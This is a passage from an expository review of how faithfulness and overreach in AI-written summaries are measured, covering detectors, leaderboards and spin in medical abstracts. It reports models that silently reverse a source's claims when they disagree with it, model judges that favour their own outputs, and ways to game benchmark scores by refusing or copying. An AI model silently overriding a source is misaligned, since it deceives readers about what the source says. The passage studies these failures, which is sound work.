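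The fact-checkers had to mark new information that relied on "external facts or deductions", but not anything that was "common knowledge" or "a logical inference". Many people would struggle to separate a logical inference from a deduction, so the fact-checkers had to make the hardest decision themselves.

The table shows how well several detectors separated summaries with errors from those without. The figures are balanced accuracy, so guessing would score 50%. The question-answering detectors generate questions from a summary and look for the answers in the source.

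| Detector | Older systems' summaries | GPT-4's and Alpaca's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval (question answering) | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 45.0% | 39.8% |
| SummaC, simplest version (entailment) | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| SummaC, trained version (entailment) | 51.2% | 46.9% |
| ChatGPT, one yes-or-no question | 73.0% | 60.3% |
| ChatGPT, find unsupported words, then verify | 73.5% | 63.9% |
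| ChatGPT, separate prompt for each error type | 73.8% | 68.0% |

A score of 39.8% is worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with the setup. The paper describes labelling a summary as nonfactual when its score was above a threshold, but a high SummaC score means good support. If the labels were the wrong way round, reversing them would raise QAFactEval to about 60% on the language models' summaries and put the other three between 50% and 53%, so they would still be poor detectors.

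ChatGPT did better, but it was worse at spotting the language models' errors than the older systems' errors. It improved when a separate prompt described each type of error, including circumstantial inference, and four worked examples raised the score on language-model summaries to 70.3%. Even then, its F1 for picking out the exact unsupported words was only 0.33. All these models are now old, so the scores don't describe current models.

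### Benign, questionable and unwanted

*FaithBench* cites the dialogue study as a reason not to treat every unsupported addition as bad, and it gives annotators two labels for grey areas. A "benign" addition is clearly missing from the source, but common sense, world knowledge or logic supports it, so a reader would accept or welcome it. An addition is "questionable" if people may disagree about how to classify it. Clear errors that aren't benign are labelled "unwanted".

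Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, labeled 660 summaries. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.748 for the two clear labels, "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.679 when benign additions counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third class. The annotators had discussed their disagreements before these figures were calculated, and alpha was as low as 0 for some of the work before that discussion.

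The choice of rule also affects which models look reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten when only unwanted additions counted, with an error rate of 49%. When questionable and benign additions counted too, its rate was 84% and it tied for seventh, while GPT-3.5 Turbo moved from second to first. The rates are high because the collection contains only summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed.

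Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, consider the grey labels too vague and offer a stricter definition. They call a sentence "Out-Dependent" if the source document doesn't entail it alone but does when combined with outside knowledge. In one example, the source says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. Connecting the two requires knowledge of golf. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page to use the label, which makes their decisions easy to check.

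About 9% of 2,044 summary sentences were Out-Dependent. Language models given these definitions in their prompts still found few of these sentences, and mostly mistook them for faithful ones.

This scheme works well for facts people can look up, but it has no category for a good guess. No web page lists Johnny's parents, and general knowledge about families makes "their son" likely without entailing it. Under Ding and colleagues' definitions, "their son" would count as "Fabricated", and so would "Johnny has red hair". The claim that treatment A beats comparator B, which has a probability of about 78%, would also get that label.

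### True, but not in the source

A detector can also accept a claim because it matches what the detector learned in training. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four large models to list every unsupported detail in a summary. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.67.

The researchers then read 150 of the errors that each model had missed. The most common kind was a detail that was true but absent from the source. For example, one source says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu. To test whether the detector missed these details because they were true, the researchers replaced them with false ones of the same kind, such as another British city in place of London. The detector caught 88.1% of the false versions, although it had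 missed all the true ones. The source supported neither version, so the detector seems to have been checking facts against its own knowledge instead of the source.

The same thing could easily happen with conclusions. If a small study finds no clear effect of exercise on mood, but a summary of it says that exercise improves mood, a detector that already rates the conclusion as true may not flag it.

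These models also flagged statements that the source did imply, and these "missed deductions" were among their most common false alarms. Because the models were also too lenient with familiar facts, making them stricter or more lenient overall would fix one problem and worsen the other. Peisakhovsky and colleagues removed 181 summaries because annotators couldn't decide whether a suspected error was real. This made the labels more reliable, but it probably removed many of the borderline inferences that matter most for detecting overreach.

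### Strict, lenient and stakes-based rules

A strict rule counts everything the source doesn't state or obviously imply as unsupported. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs its judge to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails each of its claims, and to reject the sentence when in doubt. *PrefixNLI* (2025) even creates examples of hallucination by asking a model to infer something plausible that a document never states. A strict rule is attractive because readers know the summary contains only what the source states or obviously implies. They can make the inference about Johnny themselves, but they can't easily remove it once it is in the summary.

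Zaenen and colleagues provide a useful test for this rule, which is whether the speaker could withdraw an implied meaning without contradiction. "I had the time to read your paper" suggests that the speaker read it, but the speaker could add "but I decided to go play tennis instead". Betsy could similarly add that Johnny's parents are back on Friday without contradicting anything in the conversation, so "their son" isn't entailed. The test also catches less obvious overreach. The organisers of the 2005 entailment contest accepted the claim that green cards were now difficult to get, based on a report that they were becoming more difficult to obtain. Zaenen and colleagues objected that something can become more difficult and still be easy.

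Even they accepted some outside knowledge, such as calendars, basic geometry and facts like Baghdad being in Iraq. They were also willing to count common conversational inferences when a test gave only one sentence of context.

Under a lenient rule, an inference is fair if a competent reader would make it. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) recounts Christopher Manning's defense of this rule against Zaenen and colleagues. Manning argued that annotation should feel natural to untrained people and that programs should learn the inferences people make in practice. The abstract of a 2006 talk at Stanford's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* describes the aim as drawing conclusions "as a human would", using whatever common sense that requires.

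The best argument for leniency comes from work that requires inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by researchers at the medical software company Augnito, examines notes that language models write from doctor-patient conversations. If a patient describes burning stomach pain and antacid use, the note may say "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease). Across 100 conversations, a judge that had to reject anything the conversation didn't state flagged an average of 35.2% of claims, while human annotators flagged 10.4%. A second judge, which accepted medically reasonable inferences and could consult a database of medical terms, flagged 9.1%.

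The strict judge clearly disagreed with the annotators. But similar averages don't show that the lenient judge agreed with them, since two judges can each flag about 10% of claims without flagging the same ones. The paper's example of "speculated overreach" is also an easy case. The patient reports no family history, but the note records a family history of diabetes, a contradiction any rule would reject.

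A more serious objection is that the researchers accept a diagnosis even if the doctor never named it, so a later reader of the note will probably assume that the doctor made the diagnosis, when the software did. *AgenticSum*, another 2026 project on clinical summaries, instead requires statements to be "explicitly and unambiguously" supported. The same summary could therefore pass one project's check and fail the other's.

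Ferracane and colleagues suggest that the importance of an inference should depend on the context. Inferring from talk about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes matters more than inferring that two people are related. A little decision theory makes this more precise. Suppose that, compared with leaving an inference out, stating it is worth *b* to the reader if it is right and costs *c* if it is wrong. If the inference has probability *p*, stating it pays on average when

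*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a mistake does as much harm as a correct inference does good, the threshold is 50%. If a mistake does 19 times as much harm, the threshold is 95%. A claim with a probability of 78% meets only the first threshold.

This explains why the same evidence can justify a remark about a family but not a diagnosis. However, a detector rarely has information about the stakes. "Their son" is harmless in a chat summary, but it could matter a great deal to a kindergarten deciding who may take Johnny home. The formula also tests only whether an inference is worth stating, and an inference that passes is still a guess.

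### When readers disagree

The lenient rule depends on competent readers inferring roughly the same things. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by showing each of about 500 sentence pairs to 50 people. Participants assumed the first sentence was true and moved a slider, from definitely false to definitely true, to show how likely the second was.

The researchers tested whether people disagreed only through carelessness, in which case the ratings for each pair should cluster around one right answer. They fitted two models to most of the ratings, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had set aside. Most pairs had one cluster, but about 20% had a substantial second one, and the extra clusters generally improved the predictions. In one of those pairs, people split over whether "confess that" commits the writer to the truth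 of the confession. Detectors of biased wording look for this kind of verb.

In a separate experiment, people's ratings varied more when they saw more context. The variance rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Fatigue from reading longer texts may explain some of the increase, but it should scatter the ratings rather than divide them into groups, and the measure of division roughly doubled between words and sentences before levelling off. Context seems to give people more material from which to draw different inferences.

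Pavlick and Kwiatkowski conclude that an entailment model should predict the whole spread of human answers. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) instead proposes rewriting an ambiguous sentence once for each possible meaning and classifying each version. This would help with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people, but not with the Johnny example, since everyone understands what "their son" means.

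Agreement among readers is a limited guide to whether a conclusion goes beyond its evidence, because readers can share a mistake. For example, they commonly misread a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) divide entailment into "explicit" and "implied". They trained a language model on each of four older collections of sentence pairs and tested each version on both kinds. All four versions recognised more than 90% of explicit entailments, but three recognised only 50% to 53% of implied ones, and the fourth recognised 71%. An ordinary entailment model may reject many inferences that readers find obvious.

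A detector could use the new label to flag implied claims for review. Treating them all as supported would be risky, because some of the collection's examples infer more than the text supports. In one, Teresa asks Alicia, a colleague, whether she wants to hang out later, and Alicia answers, "I could do with a stiff drink." The collection labels "Alicia hopes to spend time with Teresa later" as an implied entailment, although Havaldar and colleagues define entailment as "definitely correct". Alicia may be accepting out of politeness, or hoping to drink alone. A model trained on such examples will learn to infer motives from behaviour.

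*LongNovel* (2026) grades summaries of novels from 0 to 5. A "minor over-inference" lowers the score to 4 and "simplified causality" to 3, while significant errors in names or numbers lower it to 2. That order may suit fiction, but in a drug summary an unsupported causal claim can do more harm than a wrong name. Averaging scores can also hide disagreement. On a slider from −50 to 50, the average is 0 whether everyone chooses the middle or half the people choose each end.

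### Marking the inference

A writer can avoid much of this difficulty by marking the inference, as in "apparently their son". Some annotation rules already depend on such signals. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which checks summaries of financial texts, counts it as an error to drop a hedge and make a tentative claim definite. Ding and colleagues accept a confident statement of a quotation's content if the quotation has a clear source, but require an expression of uncertainty if the source is anonymous.

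The marker has to apply to the inference itself. In another of Havaldar's examples, Maya tells her sister Chloe that she can't donate a kidney, and braces herself for an emotional reaction. The implied claim is that Maya "realized her choice not to donate a kidney would probably devastate Chloe". The word "probably" applies to Chloe's reaction, while the inference about Maya's thoughts is stated as fact. A program that only looked for hedges would find one here and might pass the sentence.

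Marking an inference as uncertain also doesn't make it better supported. "The patient may have diabetes" is a poor inference if the only evidence is that the patient takes sugar in coffee, and it could still worry the patient or prompt an unnecessary test. "Likely PUD" is better supported, but a reader can't tell from the word "likely" whether the doctor or the software made that judgment.

Stating the evidence helps more than hedging alone. "Johnny is probably their son, since Tuesdays are Greg's days at the kindergarten" is longer than "their son Johnny", but readers can reject the inference if they think the reason is weak.

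## What do faithfulness scores for whole texts measure, and what do they miss?

Most checkers evaluate a text one claim at a time, but readers want to know whether the whole text is reliable. The checker therefore needs a rule for combining its results, and the choice of rule matters most when only the text's conclusion is inaccurate.

### From many verdicts to one number

The best-known rule takes the share of claims that a source supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used it to grade biographies written by language models, with Wikipedia as the source. Annotators split each biography into atomic claims, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, and then looked up each claim. The score for one text is

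score = supported claims / all claims

and a model's score is the average over the texts it wrote, leaving out any prompts it declined to answer.

Under the strict rule, a text passes only if the source supports every claim in it. If a supported claim counts as 1 and an unsupported one as 0, the text's score is the average of these values under the first rule and the lowest value under the strict rule.

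Suppose a summary of the breast-cancer trial makes 20 claims. Nineteen correctly report details such as the number of women and the median times. The twentieth is the conclusion, "Treatment A works better than comparator B", which the figures don't support. The summary scores 19/20, or 95%, under the first rule and fails under the strict one. The table compares it with other possible summaries.

| Summary | Share supported | Strict rule |
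|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, unsupported conclusion | 95% | Fail |
| 20 claims, wrong year of publication | 95% | Fail |
| 40 claims, unsupported conclusion | 97.5% | Fail |
| One claim: "The trial compared two treatments" | 100% | Pass |

A doctor would care far more about the wrong conclusion than the wrong year, but both rules count the two errors equally. Adding 20 more correct details raises the share of supported claims without improving the conclusion, and the summary that says almost nothing scores best.

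Weighting the claims could fix part of this. If the conclusion counted for as much as the other 19 claims together, the first summary would score 50%. But someone would have to identify the conclusion and choose its weight, and the right weight depends on what the reader will use the summary for. Min and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every claim matters equally, and they also assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists the same assumptions. These assumptions are reasonable for a person's date of birth, but much less so for a conclusion drawn from a confidence interval.

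The strict rule is safer for a reader who may act on the conclusion, but longer texts have more chances to fail it. If each claim had an independent 95% chance of being supported, a text with 20 claims would pass 36% of the time and a text with 40 claims only 13% of the time. A model can therefore improve its strict score by writing less.

The rules can also rank models differently. Suppose two models each write 100 summaries of 20 claims. The first includes one unsupported conclusion in every summary, while the second writes 95 fully supported summaries and five that are entirely invented. Both have 95% of their claims supported, but under the strict rule the first model scores 0% and the second 95%, even though the second model's five failures are much worse than any of the first's.

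In the original study, 58.3% of ChatGPT's claims were supported on average, compared with 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. ChatGPT declined about 14% of the prompts, and counting those as zero would have lowered its score to 50.0%. These systems are long out of date, but the study's results on automatic checking are still relevant. For each of the three systems that people had graded, the best automatic checker came within 1.4 percentage points of the human score, partly because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out. When used as a checker, ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a smaller model combined with a second method. But ChatGPT's errors were mostly unsupported claims it accepted, so its averages were often too high, while the smaller model's errors went in both directions. A checker can therefore estimate a model's average well and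 still be unreliable at judging whether a particular conclusion is supported.

### Asking questions instead

Before large language models could judge claims directly, some researchers compared texts by asking questions, as in QAGS (2020) and QAFactEval (2022). If a summary states that the trial enrolled 400 women, the program might generate the question "How many women did the trial enrol?" and look for "400" in the abstract. The score is the average match over all the questions.

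This method works best for names, dates and numbers. An overreaching conclusion is harder to turn into a useful question. A question-answering program asked "Which treatment worked better?" might well reply "treatment A" after reading the two medians, and the unsupported conclusion would pass. When Min and colleagues tried a version of the method on biographies, it did worse than asking directly whether each claim was true, because they couldn't control which questions the program generated.

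### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked language models by their summaries since 2023. In late 2025 it replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 from fields such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens.

1. Each model summarises every article. The prompt limits the summary to 20% of the article's length, forbids outside knowledge and adds "Do not infer."
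2. A detection model called HHEM gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. Any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.
3. The model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that fall below 0.5.

The rate leaves out refusals, so a model could lower it by refusing to summarise difficult articles. To make this visible, Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

When the new version launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Several stronger models did worse, with Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 all above 10%. This is possibly because models built for reasoning draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids, but the rate can't confirm this because an invented date and an overreaching conclusion count the same towards it.

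The rates also depend on HHEM's accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a team that included Vectara researchers tested the free version of HHEM, which the original leaderboard used. Its balanced accuracy on whole summaries was between 64% and 77% on three collections and 52.6% on FaithBench, close to the 50% expected from guessing. FaithBench is an unfair test for HHEM, because its creators chose articles on which HHEM and other detectors had given conflicting results. The new leaderboard uses a commercial version of HHEM.

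### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues' alternative, FaithJudge, gives a language model the article, a new summary to judge, and other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. If several of those summaries contain the same unsupported claim, the model has examples of that claim marked as an error and should detect it if the new summary repeats it.

FaithBench has labeled summaries from ten models for each article. To test FaithJudge, the researchers hid the labels for one summary and showed the judge model the other nine with their labels. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 summaries with clear errors (81%) and passed 176 of 203 clean ones (87%). Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method that wasn't shown labeled examples.

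These figures leave out borderline cases, which include many plausible inferences. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst addition was "benign", and 38 of the 67 whose worst was "questionable". For these summaries, its verdict is not much more informative than a coin toss, although even a perfect judge would struggle to match labels that people disagree about.

The examples do improve the ranking of models. Among the 45 possible pairs of the ten models, the old leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order from the human labels, while FaithJudge did so for six. FaithJudge is therefore a good tool for comparing models on a fixed set of articles, but it can't help someone with a new report, because nobody has marked up nine other summaries of that report.

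### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 1,719 tasks, each with a document, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. A response fails if a single informative claim in it lacks support. Three language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, judged each response, and the score was the average of the pass rates they gave. On average, the models rated their own responses about three percentage points higher than other models' responses, so using several judges reduces favouritism.

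Without a further check, a model could score well on the benchmark by giving answers that are true but useless. Asked why a company's revenue fell, for example, it could reply that the company "faced challenges". To discourage this, the judges also decide whether a response addresses the request, and the response fails if all three agree that it doesn't. This check lowered scores by 1% to 5%.

On a test set labelled by people, the original judges passed between 32% and 56% of the responses that contained unsupported claims, depending on the judge. The instructions for two of the judges also exempted opinions from needing support. That is sensible for "I would try A first", but a judge could also read "A is the preferred first choice" as an opinion and pass it without support.

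*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a second version of the benchmark, with the same tasks but new judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. The best score in the first version was 83.6%, but because the judges changed, the lower scores aren't evidence of a decline. Google built the benchmark and its own models lead it, though Kaggle, which Google owns, keeps half the tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

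Overreach is probably rarer in these tasks than in practice, because the people who wrote them had to avoid anything that required expert knowledge, mathematical or logical reasoning, or interpretation of an author's intent. Working out which conclusions a confidence interval supports, for example, requires both expert knowledge and mathematical reasoning. Some tasks could still catch overreach. One asks for a summary of a study that compared pregnancy complications in women over 40 and women aged 25 to 35, and a careless summary could easily turn that comparison into a claim about causes.

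### Omitted results

A checker that only examines the claims in a text can't detect a missing claim. "The median time to progression was 5.4 months on A and 3.4 months on B" is correct and fully supported. A summary that includes this sentence but omits the hazard ratio and its interval gets a perfect score under either rule and leaves readers believing that A was clearly better. The AI agents' write-ups that Owen and Bye examined had the same problem, because they left out repeated training runs.

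Min and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give a harmless example. A model's biography of Mary I of England states that she became queen in 1553 and describes how she lost her place in the line of succession. Every claim is accurate, but a reader would be puzzled because the biography never explains how she regained her place. The filter in FACTS Grounding wouldn't reject the biography, since it answers the request.

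To detect omissions, a checker needs a list of what the text should contain. Cheng and colleagues use such lists in another part of their benchmark, which tests answers to questions about images. People write down the essential facts for each question, and an answer passes only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. Checking only for contradictions would have favored GPT-5, which avoided them in 64.7% of its answers, compared with 58.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini covered the essential facts more often (67.7% against 59.9%) and passed slightly more often overall (46.9% against 44.1%).

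For the breast-cancer trial, the list could include "the interval is compatible with no difference" and "the result was not statistically significant". A summary with only the medians would then fail. But someone who understands the trial has to write the list, and every source needs a new one. Automatic grading of coverage is also imperfect, as its scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with human scores.

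### Misleading order and copied sentences

True sentences can also mislead through their placement. Suppose the minutes of a council meeting record that the mayor's brother owns a building firm and, several pages later, that the council awarded a bridge contract to a different company. A summary might read: "The mayor's brother owns a building firm. In May, the council awarded a contract for a new bridge." The minutes support both sentences, but together they suggest corruption. Splitting the summary into separate claims hides this, because the suggestion comes from putting the two sentences side by side. Min and colleagues warn that their score may not suit texts with "intentional or implicit deception". A judge that reads the whole summary could detect the problem, but only if it is told to count false impressions as errors.

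A model can easily get a high score by copying. Tamber and colleagues concede that a model could avoid hallucinations, as they measure them, by repeating some or all of an article. Vectara's length limit rules out copying the whole article, but a model can still repeat a few sentences word for word.

Copying a sentence from a source helps prevent overreach because the copy keeps the original's hedges and past tense. It can still lose a caveat from the next sentence, or the name of the person who said it. Wikipedia quotes a *Guardian* writer's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman, which predicts that his achievements will prove heroic. PerplexityAI copied the prediction into its biography of Boseman without the quotation marks or the writer's name, so one critic's opinion became a plain statement. Human annotators marked it as unsupported, but an automatic checker that found the same words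 in Wikipedia could easily have passed it.

A summary that copies its source also repeats the source's overstatements, and one that repeats the trial abstract's "at least as effective" gets full marks under either rule. Vectara encourages such repetition by instructing models in its prompt not to infer and to "Maintain the tone of the passage". Those instructions are reasonable for a test of faithfulness, but they mean that a low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model would question an exaggerated abstract. Models tend to repeat the spin in abstracts they summarise.

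### Models that correct their sources

Sometimes a model departs from its source because it believes the source is wrong. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of short documents. Each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were the same except for that claim, which the models could be expected to accept in one version and reject in the other. The models then summarised both. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The main measure was

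gap = faithful share for accepted claims − faithful share for rejected claims

With a plain request, every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Larger models often had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion. The gap was close to zero on debated political and historical questions, where the models had no firm belief.

The models failed in very different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on unsafe or socially sensitive claims it refused 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. A version of the open model Tulu 3 reversed 46.9% of such claims without telling the reader. Before training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it had reversed only 6.2%. A refusal is annoying but visible, whereas someone who reads a reversed summary will believe that the study found the opposite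 of what the document says.

The paper's subtitle refers to models that "silently override" their task, which describes the results on artificial documents better than those on real ones. Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation, and only two of the 4,592 responses reversed a claim. Far more often, the models softened the claim, for example by writing that the post "claims" something. The researchers count this as unfaithful when the source was more definite. But when a source claims more than its evidence supports, the softer verb may be an improvement, because it shows readers that the claim is the source's own.

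Silent correction pulls faithfulness and factuality apart. Suppose a document states that a large study found that antibiotics cure colds, which they don't. A model could summarise it in several ways:

| Summary | Matches the document? | Right about colds? |
|---|---|---|
| "The study found that antibiotics cure colds." | Yes | No |
| "Antibiotics do not cure colds." | No | Yes |
| "The study found that antibiotics do not cure colds." | No | Yes |
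| "The document says a study found that antibiotics cure colds, but this contradicts established medical knowledge." | Yes, with a disclaimer | Yes |

The third summary is the most deceptive. It attributes an invented finding to a study, but its medical content is correct, so a checker that only looked up whether antibiotics cure colds would pass it.

A faithfulness checker should catch the second and third summaries, since both contradict the document, but it might miss them for two reasons. First, benchmarks rarely include such documents. Vectara's original leaderboard, for example, left out articles with objectionable content because models might refuse to summarise them. Second, the checker may share the summariser's belief. When Zahraei and colleagues asked open models to judge whether a document entailed a claim, instead of summarising the document, the gap averaged 33.0 points on unsafe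 or sensitive topics and 13.2 points on facts and mathematics. A checker built on such a model could approve the substitution it is supposed to detect.

The fourth summary serves readers best, but not every test allows it. The instructions for two of the original FACTS Grounding judges exempted disclaimers from needing support, whereas Vectara's prompt forbids models to use their own knowledge. Zahraei and colleagues tried a similar ban, telling models to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of their own. The ban made most models more faithful, but Gemma 3 12B had often reported false claims accurately and added a disclaimer. Once disclaimers were forbidden, the faithful share of its outputs on sensitive topics fell by 26.3 percentage points.

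## Can spin in scientific abstracts be detected?

A summary that repeats an exaggerated abstract accurately passes a faithfulness check, so someone also has to check the abstract for spin. Medical researchers did this by hand long before chatbots existed. They developed categories of spin, measured how often it occurs, and rewrote 30 abstracts without it. Most tests of whether language models can detect spin build on that work.

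### How trained readers look for spin

In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) made detecting spin manageable by choosing only trials whose treatments didn't differ significantly on the primary outcome, the result a trial is mainly designed to measure. A reader can then check whether the report still presents the new treatment as beneficial or distracts from the nonsignificant result. The definition of spin covers such strategies "whatever their motive", so the reader doesn't have to decide whether the writers meant to mislead anyone.

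Two readers checked each article with a standard form, looking for three main strategies. The first is to focus on another result that was significant, such as a secondary outcome, a subgroup, or an improvement within one group of patients. Patients often get better on either treatment, so an improvement within one group doesn't show how the two treatments compare, which is what the trial was meant to test. The second strategy is to treat a non-significant difference as proof that the treatments are equivalent or that the new one is safe. The third is to stress the benefits, with or without admitting that the primary outcome showed no significant difference.

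Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015), in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, adapted the method to studies that evaluate a treatment without randomly assigning patients to it. They sorted spin into misleading reporting, inadequate interpretation and inadequate extrapolation, each covering several strategies. The table gives the more common strategies and the share of the 128 abstracts that used each one.

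| Strategy | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal language | An antiviral drug "resulted in complete resolution of retinitis" in a before-and-after study of 10 patients. | 53% |
| Little or nothing about harms | A switch of drugs "was well tolerated", although 45 of 116 patients had adverse events and 13 stopped treatment. | 27% |
| Hype | Two operations gave "excellent surgical performance". | 26% |
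| Unsupported advice to doctors | "One should not hesitate to perform an osteotomy in difficult cases." | 20% |
| Selective reporting | Online therapy reduced obsessive-compulsive symptoms, with no mention that quality of life did not improve. | 12% |
| Safety inferred from a non-significant result | A drug for seizures caused "no significant cardiovascular compromise" in a study of 54 patients. | 12% |
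| Equivalence inferred from a non-significant result | Deaths were "statistically similar" with two kinds of heart valve, although 69% and 57% of patients were alive after 20 years. | 10% |
| Extension to other patients or outcomes | A programme for colorectal cancer could affect "other cancers or chronic diseases". | 9% |

Lazarus and colleagues found at least one kind of spin in 84% of the abstracts. That figure depends heavily on how strictly one reads causal language. They counted words such as "effective" and "improve", and even "could shorten", which the press-release researchers would have graded as only conditionally causal.

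They also graded the spin in each conclusion. Spin is "low" if the conclusion expresses uncertainty and recommends further trials, "moderate" if it does only one of these, and "high" if it does neither. High spin is the closest match in this literature to an unsupported conclusion written as plain fact, and 48% of the abstracts had it. Another 19% had moderate spin and 13% had low. The scale measures how openly the writers expressed doubt, not how much they exaggerated, so a slight exaggeration stated flatly with no call for further trials is graded higher than a large exaggeration that includes "may" and calls for them.

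### How common spin is, and how often readers agree

Boutron's team examined 72 trials published in December 2006. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) used the same method on 93 heart and circulation trials from six leading journals. All the trials in both samples had non-significant primary outcomes.

| Part of the article | 72 trials from 2006 | 93 cardiovascular trials, 2015–2017 |
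|---|---|---|
| Title | 18% | 11% |
| Abstract: results | 38% | 41% |
| Abstract: conclusions | 58% | 48% |
| Main text: results | 29% | 38% |
| Main text: discussion | 43% | 38% |
| Main text: conclusions | 50% | 54% |

Later papers often round the 58% to "about 60% of abstracts". The figure applies only to trials with non-significant primary outcomes, so it doesn't mean that most trial abstracts contain spin. In the cardiovascular sample, 57% of abstracts and 67% of main texts had spin in at least one section, but most of the spin in conclusions was low-level. Only 5% of the abstracts had high-level spin in their conclusions. Khan and colleagues' definition of high-level spin also required that the conclusion fail to acknowledge the non-significant result.

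Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 earlier reports and found that the share of trial abstracts with spin ranged from 10% to 84%, partly because researchers had defined spin differently. Recent studies found spin in 53% of 66 allergy and immunology abstracts (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025, *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*) and in 35% of 71 myeloma trials (*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*).

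Readers don't always agree about which texts contain spin. Khan's two reviewers reached kappas between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the section. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, report a mean kappa of 0.56. If half the texts had spin, two trained readers with that kappa would have agreed on 78% of the texts. Their task may have been harder, because Yavchitz and colleagues had extended the classification to also cover trials with significant results. Most teams settle disagreements by discussion, which produces a single label but hides how doubtful it was. A detector that matches such labels only 80% of the time may therefore do about as well as a second reader.

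### Does spin mislead readers?

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested this with a randomised trial. They chose 30 cancer trials with non-significant primary outcomes and exaggerated conclusions, and rewrote each abstract without the spin, keeping it within 25 words of its original length and hiding the names of the drugs. The breast-cancer abstract is one of the 30. Then 300 clinicians each read one abstract, half with spin and half without, and rated the treatment's likely benefit from 0 to 10.

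Spin raised the average rating by 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). It also raised the clinicians' interest in reading the full article by 0.77 points. But they rated the trials with spun abstracts 0.59 points less rigorous, so some of them probably noticed that something was wrong.

A later study, *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* (2026), estimated the effect on clinicians and clinical researchers at 0.53 points, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.07. It concludes that spin "did not convincingly impact" their perception of the treatment. But the estimate is close to the earlier one, and the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 1.8, too close to 1 to clearly favor either hypothesis. The effect on professionals is probably real but small. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health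 news* found that patients and caregivers also rated treatments as more beneficial after reading news stories with spin.

Spin in abstracts also spreads to press releases and news stories. Yavchitz and colleagues compared 70 trial reports with the press releases about them. Spin appeared in 26 of the 28 press releases for trials whose abstract conclusions had spin, but in only 7 of the other 42. They also found news stories about 41 of the trials, and every story about a trial whose abstract had spin contained spin too. Press officers and journalists seem to have picked up most of it from the scientists. A chatbot that summarises abstracts could pick it up in the same way.

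### DeSpin, a tool from before chatbots

In *DeSpin*, Koroleva, Kamath and colleagues (2020) presented the first program for detecting spin. They argued that spin is too varied for a single yes-or-no classifier, so their program looks for three specific kinds and leaves the final decision to a person.

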